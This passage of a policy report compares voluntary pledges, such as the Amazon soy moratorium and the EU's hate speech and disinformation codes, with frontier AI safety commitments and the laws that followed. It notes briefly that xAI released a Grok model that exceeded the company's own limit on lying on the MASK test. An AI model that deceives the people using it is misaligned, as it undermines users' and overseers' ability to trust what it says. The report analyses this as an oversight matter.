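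In 2010 the Consumer Goods Forum, which represents large manufacturers and retailers, resolved to help achieve zero net deforestation by 2020. Its plan focused on palm oil, soy, beef and paper. Companies did not meet the goal by the deadline. No company lost the right to sell its products as a result, and the forum continued to coordinate its members' work on forests.

A company that buys soy or palm oil through several middlemen may not know which farm grew it. Even if it finds out and refuses to buy, the farmer can sell to a less careful buyer. The soy traders largely solved both problems in the Amazon by acting together.

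### How soy traders enforced a ban

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report linking three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to deforestation in the Amazon. Two trade associations responded that July with a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land. Their members bought about 90% of the soy grown in the Amazon, so a farmer who grew soy on newly cleared land had few other buyers.

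The traders kept renewing the ban, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely. They also weakened it once, by moving the cut-off date from July 2006 to July 2008 to match a change in Brazilian law. Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues (2020), in *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation*, describe how the ban worked:

1. A working group of traders, campaigners and government agencies mapped soy fields in the Amazon every year.
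2. In municipalities with a sizeable soy crop, it compared new fields with the government's satellite record of deforestation.
3. It used a public property register and visits to farms to find out who was responsible.
4. It listed the farms that had broken the rule.
5. Traders had to check this list before buying.

*Brazil's Soy Moratorium* (Gibbs, Rausch and colleagues, 2015) found that in the two years before the moratorium, farmers cleared forest for nearly 30% of new soy land in the Amazon. By 2014 the share was about 1%, even though the soy area had grown by 1.3 million hectares. Farmers were mostly planting on already cleared land.

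Farmers seem to have taken the traders' moratorium more seriously than the law. In Mato Grosso, the state that grew most of the Amazon's soy, at least 627 soy farms cleared forest illegally during the moratorium, while traders excluded only 115 for breaking it. These numbers overstate the difference, because the moratorium applied only to the part of a farm where soy was growing, so a farmer could illegally clear another part and still sell soy to the traders.

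### How much forest the moratorium saved

Deforestation was falling before the ban began, and the Brazilian government was also cracking down on forest clearing, so a before-and-after comparison cannot show what the traders achieved. Heilmayr and colleagues isolated the ban's effect by relying on its limits. It covered the Amazon but not the Cerrado, a neighbouring region of savanna and woodland, and it affected only land where soy would grow.

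They looked at more than 279,000 points that had been forest, and compared deforestation before and after 2006. In the Amazon, the annual rate on land suited to soy fell by 0.98 percentage points more than on other land. Some of this might have had nothing to do with the ban, since a fall in soy prices, for example, would also discourage clearing. In the Cerrado, where a fall in prices would have had a similar effect but the ban did not apply, the equivalent figure was 0.42. Subtracting it gives

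0.98 − 0.42 = 0.56.

In the full model, which also accounts for local conditions, the estimated effect is 0.66 (±0.32) percentage points a year. By this estimate, the ban reduced deforestation on soy-suitable Amazon land by 35% (±16 points) and saved about 18,000 (±9,000) square kilometres of forest in its first decade. Given these margins of error, the benefit was probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

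The method assumes that the two regions would have followed similar paths without the ban. They did before 2006, which makes the assumption more believable but does not prove it. The ban could also have pushed farmers to clear land elsewhere. Heilmayr and colleagues found no sign of this nearby but could not rule it out further away. *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* (Rausch, Reis and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges later evidence that some of the pressure may have moved to regions such as the Cerrado.

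The most useful result for AI policy is that the working group monitored only part of the Brazilian Amazon, although the ban in theory covered all of it. Many farms were also missing from the property register.

| Soy-suitable land under the ban | Change in annual deforestation rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Neither monitored nor registered | −0.16, not statistically significant |
| Monitored by the working group | −1.14 |
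| Registered | −1.15 |
| Both | −1.53 |

The traders' threat had no measurable effect where nobody could tell which farms had broken the rule, and registration had no measurable effect where the ban did not apply. Selection may explain part of this pattern, because farmers who already planned to sell to the traders had more reason to register. But the results fit well with the simpler explanation that farmers responded when someone could catch them and then refuse to buy from them.

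The government deserves much of the credit for the fall in deforestation. It supplied the satellite data and the register, and its own policies also reduced clearing. Heilmayr and colleagues estimate that the moratorium caused only about a quarter of the fall on soy-suitable Amazon land between 2002 and 2016.

### Why the traders left

The moratorium was stricter than Brazilian law, which lets landowners in the Amazon clear up to 20% of their property. Farmers who cleared land legally after July 2008 still could not sell soy grown on it to the traders. According to Dialogue Earth, two farmers' associations complained that the ban limited production and the state's power to set its own deforestation rules.

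Their allies in government attacked the ban in two ways. In 2024, Mato Grosso passed a law denying tax benefits to companies that set stricter environmental standards for buying crops than the law required. In 2025, Brazil's competition authority temporarily suspended the agreement and exposed the companies to possible fines. Brasil de Fato's *Brazil's agribusiness giants quit soy moratorium, raising deforestation risks in the Amazon* (2026) reports that the case began with a complaint from the lower house's agriculture committee, whose chair grows soy.

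De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner (2026), in *Revive Brazil's soy moratorium*, criticised the authority for calling the agreement "anticompetitive" and overlooking its benefits to society. Still, the authority had a serious question to investigate, because the main buyers in a market had agreed not to buy from certain sellers. Rausch and colleagues found that farmers under the ban received about the same prices as those nearby, which is evidence against price-fixing.

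The state tax law took effect in January 2026. In the first days of the month, the traders' association told Mato Grosso's government that it and many of its members were leaving the soy moratorium, according to Reuters' *Major Brazilian grain traders quit Amazon conservation pact* (2026). Individual companies could have stayed and given up the tax benefits. By July, none remained on the list of signatories, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

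On 12 August, Brazil's Supreme Court declared the moratorium constitutional but upheld the state laws, according to *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy moratorium* (Sá Pessoa, 2026). *STF extingue processos sobre Moratória da Soja na Justiça e Cade* (O Tempo, 2026) reports that the ruling also ended the competition authority's case. Traders could therefore lawfully revive the moratorium, but states could still penalize them for it. The traders' association welcomed the ruling and referred to the moratorium in the past tense. In late November, *Fim de "moratória da soja" ameaça a Amazônia* (Garattoni, 2026) still described the moratorium as abandoned.

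Rausch and colleagues expect the end of the ban to cause another 1.4 million hectares of deforestation over ten years, with a margin of error of about half that. The forecast assumes the ban would have kept working as well as in its first decade. WWF's Swiss branch funded the research, and WWF and Greenpeace had taken part in both the working group and the court case, so the researchers were not neutral. But their forecast uses the effect that Heilmayr and colleagues estimated years earlier, before the traders left.

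Government support had made the moratorium work. It ended when traders abandoned it because of government opposition, not because critics had shown that it failed. Farmers fought the moratorium partly because it restricted them, while few chemical companies had reason to fight Responsible Care because it required so little of them.

### Which conditions frontier AI meets

Gibbs and colleagues credited the moratorium's success to the small number of buyers, simple rules, open and efficient monitoring, government action against deforestation, and the involvement of campaigners and public agencies.

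| Condition | Soy moratorium | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Frontier AI under the Seoul text |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few companies control most of the market | Yes, about 90% of Amazon soy | Partly, since members made most of the industry's output but hundreds of companies stayed out | Mostly, though DeepSeek never signed |
| A simple rule | No soy from land cleared after July 2008 | No, companies set their own targets | Only the deadline for safety frameworks |
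| Measurement by outsiders | Yes, by satellite and farm visits | Public emissions data, but the programme relied on self-assessment | Partly, with the developer's consent before release |
| Someone who refuses to deal with violators | Yes, the traders | No, the association expelled nobody | None known |
| Government support | Yes, until states and the competition authority turned against it | Little, unlike in nuclear power | AISI's tests, and newer laws in some places |

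Frontier AI's main advantage here is that a small group of companies builds most of the leading models. But small numbers helped in the Amazon because the few companies were buyers who could punish thousands of farmers. A few AI developers may instead prefer to keep quiet about one another's lapses.

Governments could simplify the rules without new technology. A rule to publish the safety report on the day of release is as clear as the soy traders' cut-off date. A rule to keep severe risks below a threshold is harder to simplify because experts still disagree about how to measure those risks.

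Outsiders can measure only part of what the developers promised. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and researchers often do, but many of the Seoul promises concern what happens before release. Outsiders have no record of a developer's tests comparable to the satellite images that show, even years later, when a farmer cleared a field.

The biggest gap is the lack of buyers that enforce the commitments. Governments, large businesses and cloud companies could do this by refusing to use or sell a model that has no safety report. Cloud companies are most like the soy traders, since many customers reach AI models through them. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop models and have invested in other developers, so they would be judging their own products, their investments and their rivals. A joint refusal could also lead to the kind of antitrust complaint that the banks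 and the soy traders faced. A government refusing a model as a customer would avoid most of that problem.

Refusing to buy would also be harder for an AI customer than it was for a soy trader, who could buy the same beans from another farm. A business that has built its software around one model may need weeks of work to switch, and the replacement model may be worse.

### Where the comparison fails

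Under the soy moratorium, traders promised to police farmers. The traders gave up some supply, but much of the burden fell on the farmers, none of whom had signed the agreement. Developers at Seoul promised to restrain themselves, so Responsible Care and the emissions targets are closer comparisons, and their results are less encouraging. The moratorium is a better guide to what a customer or cloud company might achieve by enforcing rules on developers.

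Success also means something different for deforestation pledges than for AI commitments. Cutting deforestation by 35% is a major achievement, because every hectare saved has value even if farmers clear others. The Seoul commitments are partly meant to prevent catastrophes that a single model could cause. Even if most developers kept their promises, one careless company could still cause such a catastrophe by releasing a dangerous model.

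The soy traders also had time to act. They could add a farm to the list a year after its owner cleared the land, and soy from that field would still be hard to sell for as long as the ban lasted. AI developers release new models every few months, so by the time an outsider establishes that a safety report was missing or inadequate, the company may have earned most of its money from the model and moved on to the next one.

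King and Lenox could measure toxic emissions, and Heilmayr and colleagues could measure forest loss, but nobody has a comparable measure of how much the Seoul commitments reduced the risk of a catastrophe. METR can count how many companies published a safety framework, but that is more like counting the chemical companies that adopted the Responsible Care codes than measuring their emissions.

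## Online platform pledges: from voluntary codes to fines

Online platforms agreed to voluntary EU codes on hate speech in 2016 and disinformation in 2018, and the EU later passed a law covering much of the same ground. No company has paid a fine for breaking or leaving either code. But Twitter, now called X, left the disinformation code in May 2023 and was fined €120 million under the law in December 2025, with more than half of that sum for failings close to subjects the code had covered. The law gave the EU a means of enforcement that the Seoul commitments lack, though the first fine came more than nine years after the first code.

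### Removal rates under the hate speech code

The European Commission, the EU's executive arm, launched its code of conduct on illegal hate speech on 31 May 2016 with Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube. *6th Evaluation of Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* (Pingen, 2021) lists seven services that joined later, including Instagram, TikTok and LinkedIn. The companies' main promise was to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours and remove posts where necessary.

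The Commission relied on organisations around the EU to check the companies' performance, rather than on the companies' own accounts. In each monitoring round, these organisations reported posts they considered illegal, then recorded how quickly each company responded and whether it removed the posts. They used a common method, so the Commission could compare rounds.

Companies removed 28% of the reported posts in the first round, in late 2016, and 70% in the round published in early 2018. The removal rate stayed near that level until 2020, then fell.

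| Round | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported posts removed |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 90.4% | 71% |
| 2021 | 81% | 62.5% |
| 2022 | 64.4% | 63.6% |

It isn't obvious why the average removal rate fell in 2021. According to the European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2021), Instagram's rate rose from 42% to 66.2% and Twitter's from 35.9% to 49.8%, while TikTok removed 80.1% in its first round. Either some of the other companies did much worse or more of the reports went to platforms with low rates. The decline was broader the next year. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) reports that most platforms removed less than in 2021, with YouTube the exception, and that only TikTok had become faster.

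A lower removal rate is not always worse, since a company may be right that a reported post is legal. The slower reviews are harder to excuse. But 64.4% is still a majority, so on average the companies were keeping their promise about speed even though they took longer to answer. The European Commission could not impose a penalty, so it could only publish the figures in its *EU Code of Conduct against online hate speech* (2022) and call them a slowdown.

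The monitoring was still far better than any the Seoul signatories face. As with satellite monitoring of the Amazon, outsiders could measure what companies did without their permission, and they found a decline that the companies had little reason to announce.

### The disinformation code and Twitter's exit

Disinformation is harder to monitor by reporting a sample of posts and counting how many the platforms remove, because much of it is legal. Under the Code of Practice on Disinformation, which began in 2018, the platforms reported on themselves.

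A European Commission assessment in 2020 found that this had not worked well. According to the Commission's *Questions and Answers* on the later version, companies had applied the code inconsistently and incompletely across platforms and countries, and its commitments left gaps. The code also lacked proper monitoring with performance indicators and a commitment to give researchers data. Without that monitoring and data access, the Commission had little way to check what the platforms reported.

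The signatories presented a stronger version in June 2022, with 44 commitments. Agence Europe's *European Commission launches code of practice to combat online disinformation* describes sections on labelling political advertisements, with details of who paid for them, and on giving researchers better access to data. A new working group would monitor progress. But the European Commission states that signatories decide which commitments they take on. A platform could therefore decline the parts it disliked and remain a signatory in good standing. The Commission also states that it does not endorse the code.

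Thierry Breton, then the EU commissioner for the internal market, made the new code sound tougher than that. In a statement quoted by the technology site TechYes, he said that very large platforms risked fines of up to 6% of global turnover if they "repeatedly break the Code and do not carry out risk mitigation measures properly". But the Digital Services Act was about to make reducing risks a legal duty, and the fine would be for failing in that duty, not for breaking the code alone.

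Twitter had agreed to follow the code before Elon Musk bought the company in late 2022. Krukowska (2023), in *Twitter Withdraws From EU Disinformation Code, Commissioner Says*, reports that it was the only major platform that failed to submit a complete report in early 2023. The Commission said that February that Twitter's report was short of data and contained no commitment to empower fact-checkers. This was an official reproach, level 3 on this report's scale, and went further than anything a British minister said about Google's conduct under the Seoul commitments. It was also easy to make, because the other platforms' complete reports showed what Twitter's was missing.

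Twitter left the code in May 2023 despite the reproach, and the Commission could not stop it. Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the Commission, insisted that the code remained "strong", according to Carbonaro and Khatsenkova (2023) in *‘Bye, bye birdie’*. Breton tweeted, "You can run but you can't hide," and added that fighting disinformation would be a legal obligation from 25 August. Hendrix (2023) reproduces the tweet in *Musk's Twitter Ditches EU Code of Practice on Disinformation*.

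Leaving the voluntary code freed Twitter only from reporting and from the commitments that went beyond the law, whereas a bank that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance was freed from its promise entirely. The law began to apply to Twitter three months after it left the code.

### What changed when the codes joined the law

The Digital Services Act regulates online platforms and search engines, with the heaviest duties for those that reach at least 10% of the EU's population each month. These companies must assess and reduce the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections and public security (Peers, 2026, *Digital Services Act*). They must also undergo independent audits, publish a searchable record of advertisements and give researchers data. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for a breach.

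In January 2025 the Commission brought the hate speech code into this framework. The disinformation code followed on 13 February and took effect in its new form on 1 July, according to Jahangir (2025), *The EU’s Code of Practice on Disinformation is Now Part*. All the major platforms except X agreed to the change, as Agence Europe's *Code of Practice on Disinformation becomes an integral part* reports. *Discover the Code of Conduct on Disinformation*, on the signatories' Transparency Centre website, explains that the text hardly changed beyond technical amendments and small edits to the preamble.

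What changed was the use that auditors and the Commission could make of it:

- **Audits.** The largest platforms already needed an independent audit every year. The auditor now also checks whether a signatory has kept its commitments under the codes.
- **Evidence of compliance.** The European Commission may treat full adherence to the disinformation code as an appropriate way to reduce risks, and it uses the code as a benchmark when it judges whether a platform has obeyed the Act.
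- **No safe harbour.** Joining a code does not prove that a company complies. Agence Europe's *European Commission officially integrates Code of Conduct on countering hate speech* quotes the Commission as reserving its judgment "on a case-by-case basis".
- **No fine for leaving.** Both codes remain voluntary. The Act's preamble lets the Commission take into account a company's unexplained refusal to join a code, but only as part of deciding whether it broke a duty in the Act.

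If a platform promises under the disinformation code to give researchers data and then doesn't, an auditor can now record the failure and the Commission can demand an explanation. But to impose a fine, the Commission must still prove that the platform breached the Digital Services Act, for example by failing to reduce a risk to elections. If the platform leaves the code first, the auditor can no longer check that promise, but the Commission can still pursue the same breach. The EU has since built a similar arrangement around its AI Act, with a code of practice for developers of general-purpose models.

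The revised hate speech code also raised the standard for speed, requiring platforms to review at least two-thirds of reports within 24 hours. They would have met this target easily in 2020 and 2021 and just missed it in 2022. The target seems to take the recent decline into account, and it is lower than what the companies once achieved without any legal pressure.

### Three fines, none for breaking a code

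By 6 November 2026 the Commission had imposed three fines under the Act, according to the European Commission's list of its enforcement steps.

| Company | Fine | Date | Time since the case opened | Reason | Overlap with the codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | €120 million | 5 December 2025 | Almost 24 months | Deceptive blue checkmarks, a poor record of advertisements and barriers to researchers | The last two are close to subjects in the disinformation code |
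| Temu | €200 million | 28 May 2026 | 19 months | Failures similar to AliExpress's | None |
| AliExpress | €550 million | 20 July 2026 | 28 months | Failure to assess and reduce the risk of illegal, unsafe and counterfeit products | None |

The two larger fines went to shopping sites and had nothing to do with hate speech or disinformation. *EU Turns to Online Marketplaces After Record AliExpress Fine* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that AliExpress called its penalty disproportionate. JURIST's *European Commission fines AliExpress €550 million for breaching Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that the company had let sellers keep trading when it should already have penalised them.

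X's case is closer. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 5.12.2025* (2025) splits the fine into €45 million for the checkmarks, €35 million for the advertising record and €40 million for obstructing researchers. The last two total €75 million, or 62.5% of the fine. But the Commission imposed them for breaches of the Act from 28 August 2023, when X's duties under it began. X had already left the code by then, so it was no longer bound by the code's commitments.

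The evidence on X shows that a regulator can establish specific facts when a company has to answer. French researchers found only 58% of a random sample of advertisements seen by X users in the company's public record. *What the EU's X Decision Reveals About How the DSA Is Enforced* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that X's search tool made users wait 3 minutes and 20 seconds for each report, even an empty one, because it was programmed to check for updates 100 times at two-second intervals. X approved no researcher's application for data before 26 January 2024, and by May it had rejected 95.8% of applications.

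Some of this behaviour changed once the Commission asked about it. On 12 October 2023 the Commission formally requested information from X, partly about researchers' access. X created an application form on 9 November and finished replying on 17 November. The form turned out to be nearly useless to most applicants, so the request did little to improve access. Still, X answered a legal request in just over five weeks, while Google took months to answer reporters' question about AISI and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

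X also made arguments similar to those in the Seoul disputes. It said that the wording was vague and open to other interpretations, and that the Commission had given no guidance, and it cited its own audit in support. The Commission replied that it did not have to accept an audit at face value, and that a company of X's size could have taken legal advice. It did treat the newness of the law as a reason for a smaller fine. When OpenAI called its own safety rules ambiguous in 2026, nobody had the authority to rule on that claim.

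The decision names X, Musk personally, and X.AI Holdings, then xAI's parent company. In the same year, xAI missed its own deadline for a safety framework and released Grok 4 without a safety report. These failures broke a promise but not a law, and xAI suffered only bad press. They differ from X's legal violations, but it is hard to believe that a missing advertising database is more serious.

### Settlements, delays and American opposition

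A company can avoid a fine by offering changes that the Commission then makes legally binding. On the day it fined X, the Commission accepted TikTok's offer to improve its advertising library, according to Slaughter and May's *X fined €120m for breaches of EU Digital Services Act*. Like summit pledges, these commitments begin as a company's own offer, but the Commission can fine a company for breaking one. This is probably the Act's most useful feature for anyone designing a better pledge, because the company helps choose the terms but cannot later change them alone.

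The fines also led X and Temu to propose changes, and the Commission accepted X's plan in July 2026 and Temu's in October. The Commission can impose daily penalties if X does not comply with the decision, which gives it more lasting influence than a single payment would. Fabbri suspects that large platforms mind having their inner workings exposed more than fines of this size.

The process is slow, however. X's breaches had lasted at least 27 months when the Commission fined it, and the Commission accepted the plan seven months later. A frontier developer could release several generations of models in that time. The Commission also keeps most of its evidence secret. Republicans on the US House Judiciary Committee released the X decision in January 2026, before the Commission had published it. The Commission's website now links to the text.

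X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X's case. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that the EU was enforcing its law objectively and was ready to defend the case (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Backing pledges with law therefore doesn't prevent political conflict when regulators confront an American company. It may even increase the conflict, since no government has gone to court over a press release criticising a company.

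The cases closest to the two codes were still unfinished. The Commission opened a fourth case against X in December 2023, about illegal content and the manipulation of information, and had announced no decision on it by November 2026. Preliminary findings against Meta and TikTok from October 2025, on researchers' access to data, could lead to the first fines on companies that had joined the converted disinformation code. On 3 December 2026 the Commission issued another preliminary finding against Meta, over scam advertisements. According to the European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), the risk had remained largely unchanged through Meta's first four annual risk assessments. Even under a legal duty to assess risks, a company can submit assessments for years before anyone establishes that they were inadequate.

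The Act has also begun to affect frontier developers. In January 2026 the Commission opened an investigation into Grok on X, and in August it designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. OpenAI will have to assess the risks ChatGPT creates for the public, but that is a different task from testing an unreleased model for dangerous capabilities.

### The Munich accord on elections

In February 2024, twenty technology companies made another promise about disinformation, this time without a law to back it. At the Munich Security Conference, they announced an accord to combat deceptive uses of AI in that year's elections. They included X, TikTok and eight of the companies that would sign the Seoul commitments three months later, among them Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. The signatories promised to work on detecting and labelling deceptive content and to be open with the public about their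 efforts. The accord covered only 2024 and did not appoint anyone to check whether the companies kept their promises.

The Brennan Center for Justice, an American law and policy institute, tried to check in early 2025 whether the companies had kept their promises, relying largely on the companies' own publications. It found that the companies had reported unevenly on their promises and that outsiders could verify little of what they reported. Some had published real work on labelling and detection. But without a common reporting format, it could be hard to tell a company that had done little from one that had done more but reported little of it.

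The accord's short term made this worse, because the elections were over and the promises had expired by the time anyone could compare the companies' accounts. The EU's disinformation code also had weak reporting in its early years, but it lasted long enough for the Commission to find the faults and ask for a better version.

### Did the codes hasten the law or delay it?

The argument that the codes helped is that they shaped the Act. In a 2021 press release, *EU Code of Conduct against illegal hate speech online*, the European Commission wrote that it had built on its experience with the code and its monitoring when it drafted duties to handle reports of illegal content and tell users the outcome. The disinformation code seems to have influenced the Act too. The 2020 assessment criticized the lack of monitoring and of data for researchers, and the Act requires both audits and access to data.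 By 2022 the signatories were writing their new code to fit into the Act.

The Commission sponsored both codes and then proposed the law, so it has good reason to describe them as steps in a sensible plan. The dates suggest that the codes may have delayed legislation. The Commission proposed the Act in December 2020, four and a half years after the hate speech code began. For most of that time it was publishing removal rates that rose or held steady, which made it easier to argue that companies were dealing with the problem themselves. Germany passed its own law on illegal posts in 2017, with fines of up to €50 million, so legislation was at least possible by then.

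The argument that voluntary codes delayed legislation is more convincing for the hate speech code than for the disinformation code. Illegal hate speech is a fairly clear target for a law, as Germany showed, and good early figures gave the EU a reason to put one off. It is hard to see how the first disinformation code delayed a law, because one against disinformation would have been much harder to write without restricting legal speech, and the Commission proposed the Act within months of criticising that code.

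The codes probably improved the EU's law and, in the case of hate speech, delayed it somewhat. Both effects depended on the Commission, which ran the monitoring or read the reports each year and could propose legislation when it was dissatisfied. No summit host has played that role for the Seoul commitments. If voluntary AI pledges also delay legislation, governments may not get the evidence that made the EU's delay partly worthwhile.

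## When a pledge becomes a legal duty

California and the EU have turned several of the Seoul promises into legal duties, and New York is due to follow on 1 January 2027. California can now fine a large developer that releases a frontier model without a safety report or ignores its own safety framework. As of early December 2026, neither California nor the EU is known to have fined a frontier developer under these laws. Both let companies write many of the rules they must follow. xAI missed its own 2025 deadline but has since published a version of its framework near each of the main legal dates. The latest version has fewer hard limits than the previous one.

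### What the laws require

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, on 29 September 2025. SB 53, formally the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, is the first state law aimed specifically at the safety of frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. It applies to companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but most of its duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it. By the day they deploy a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarises their assessments of catastrophic risk and the extent to which outside evaluators were involved.

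The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. The developer must then evaluate the model, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that sets out how to do this. As with the codes for online platforms, signing is voluntary, and developers can be fined for breaking the Act rather than the code. Meta refused to sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

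New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after she and legislators agreed on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The bill legislators had passed would have banned the release of a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amendments removed that ban and cut the maximum penalties by 90%.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | EU (AI Act) |
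|---|---|---|---|
| Who has the main duties | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Large developers, defined much as in California | Developers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 2 August 2025, with fines possible from 2 August 2026 |
| Enforcer | State attorney general | State attorney general, with a new oversight office | European Commission |
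| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

Developers have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the EU market before August 2025 into line.

The two laws already in force cover most of the Seoul text, but they treat its promises differently.

| Seoul promise | California | EU, including the code of practice |
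|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety framework | Publish it, follow it and review it every year | Give it to the Commission's AI Office; publish a summary if necessary |
| Explain changes to the public | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days | Give the AI Office the changes and reasons |
| Assess models before deployment (I) | Summarise the assessments by release day | Evaluate the model and reduce its risks |
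| Consider outside evaluations "as appropriate" (I) | No duty to use outside evaluators | Use them, with some exceptions |
| Stop if risks cannot stay below the thresholds (IV) | Only if the company's own framework requires it | Go ahead only if risks are acceptable; the Commission can order a model's withdrawal |
| Be transparent with the public (VII) | Yes, by release day | Mostly to the AI Office |
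| Explain how outsiders take part, "if at all" (VIII) | Yes, for each new frontier model | Mostly to the AI Office |

California's law mainly informs the public, through a report due on a fixed date, while the EU's mainly informs a regulator, which can see more but doesn't have to share it. Mistral signed the EU's code of practice, so if it has a model above the EU's threshold, it should have given the AI Office the framework it never published for the Seoul commitments.

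Neither law fully adopts paragraph IV's promise to stop, though the EU's comes closer. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) is intended to create more transparency, and it states that safety will also depend on developers "taking due care". A large developer whose framework includes a promise to pause must keep it, but can lawfully remove the promise first. Anthropic made this kind of revision in February 2026. The Seoul preamble also allows companies to change their approach if they explain why, and California mainly adds a 30-day limit for the explanation.

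### Gemini 2.5 Pro under California's law

If California's law had been in force in March 2025, Google would probably have broken it. The law would have required a report on Gemini 2.5 Pro on release day. Google published its first model card late, and the card lacked the risk assessment results and the account of outside testers that the law requires.

Google could still have argued that the model was experimental. California defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the primary purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. That wording gives some support to Tulsee Doshi's explanation that Google collects feedback on such releases and improves them. But Google would struggle to show that it offered the model free to hundreds of millions of people mainly to evaluate it.

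A company can redact its report to protect trade secrets, public safety or national security, much as paragraph VII allows. But it must describe what it has left out and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the full version for five years. Google did not explain in 2025 why it had left out the testers' names.

### Small fines and late amendments

A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue. If a developer put its chance of being fined at one in four, the expected fine would be $250,000, which is very little compared with the value of releasing a flagship model a few weeks early. A public finding that the company broke the law might hurt more. The EU can impose much larger fines. A fine of 3% of annual revenue would be about $10.5 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent, based on its 2024 revenue of about $350 billion.

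According to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill, amendments cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and removed contractors from the whistleblower protections. Other amendments made companies' risk assessments of their internally used models confidential and limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that actually cause harm. That last change may help explain why California officials decided that OpenAI did not have to report the Hugging Face break-in.

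Congress could also override state laws. In July 2026, a Republican and a Democrat introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would provide for independent evaluations, compliance audits and incident reports. According to Defense One's *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill was still pending in August, and a supporter wanted to add rules on containing models during tests.

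Anthropic has proposed its own federal bill, according to *Anthropic wrote its own AI safety bill, and quietly sent it* (BagheeraAltered, 2026), a newsletter's summary of a Politico report. The bill would let a federal judge halt a model, a power California lacks, but only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also override some state laws on disclosure and incident reporting, which might remove some of the disclosures that outsiders need to notice a problem.

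### What the law changed at xAI

xAI published little about safety voluntarily, so its frameworks offer a rough before-and-after test of what legal duties add.

| Version | Nearest legal date | Limits on release |
|---|---|---|
| Draft, 10 February 2025 | None | Examples only, and xAI could exceed them if it thought the benefits outweighed the risks |
| 20 August 2025 | EU duties had begun 18 days earlier | Included a limit on lying: less than half the time on the MASK test |
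| 30 December 2025 | California's law took effect two days later | Same limit on lying; also, the model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry |
| 30 June 2026 | The EU could impose fines 33 days later | xAI must judge the risks acceptable; no numbers in the sections on weapons or loss of control |

xAI's timing suggests that it took legal deadlines more seriously than its own. It let its deadline of 10 May 2025 pass without comment, but published a framework two days before California's law took effect. xAI stated in the framework that the document complied with the law, and it adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, which covers single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage.

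In the December framework, xAI wrote only that it "may publish" benchmark results and information about how well it was following its own rules. But since January 2026, the law has required xAI to publish risk assessments for its new frontier models, assuming it counts as a large developer.

The June framework is more thorough about procedure. xAI follows the EU code's four areas of risk, including the use of models to manipulate people on a large scale. The company promises a full risk assessment at least once a year, and smaller ones after events such as serious incidents. It also makes its evaluations "a precondition for release". On paper, this supplies the link between tests and release decisions that the Future of Life Institute's reviewers had found missing.

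But the June version of the framework is also harder to check. It replaces the limits on lying and on answering restricted questions with "risk acceptance criteria" that include an unspecified margin of safety. Under the December version, anyone who ran MASK on a new Grok model could see whether xAI had broken its rule, but now they would first have to know what xAI considers acceptable.

The legal duty may have encouraged developers to keep their frameworks vague. In 2025, xAI faced only criticism for releasing Grok Code Fast 1 when the model exceeded the company's own limit on lying. From January 2026, xAI could have been fined in California for the same conduct, because it failed to follow its own framework. A developer can reduce the risk of a fine by testing more carefully or by removing numerical limits from its framework.

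A more innocent explanation is that xAI may still have numerical limits that the public cannot see. The EU code calls for measurable tiers of risk but lets a company give the full framework to the AI Office and publish only a summary. xAI had also warned in December that it might replace its benchmarks as better ones appeared.

One company's documents aren't enough to show how much the law achieved. xAI came under California law, EU law and new ownership within a year, while reporters and campaigners were criticising it, so the effects are hard to separate. A company can also improve its written framework without its engineers testing models more carefully. Comparing developers just above and just below California's $500 million revenue threshold would be a better test, but very few companies train such large models.

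### Accusations that OpenAI broke the law

California's law had been in force for about five weeks when The Midas Project first accused OpenAI of breaking it, over the missing safeguards report for GPT-5.3-Codex. The attorney general's office told Fortune that it could not confirm or deny any investigation.

OpenAI denied this accusation and those The Midas Project had added by September, and the state is not known to have fined or sued the company. Only the attorney general can sue under the law, so The Midas Project cannot. The lack of known enforcement doesn't show that OpenAI complied. The attorney general's office may be investigating, may have found no violation, or may have other priorities.

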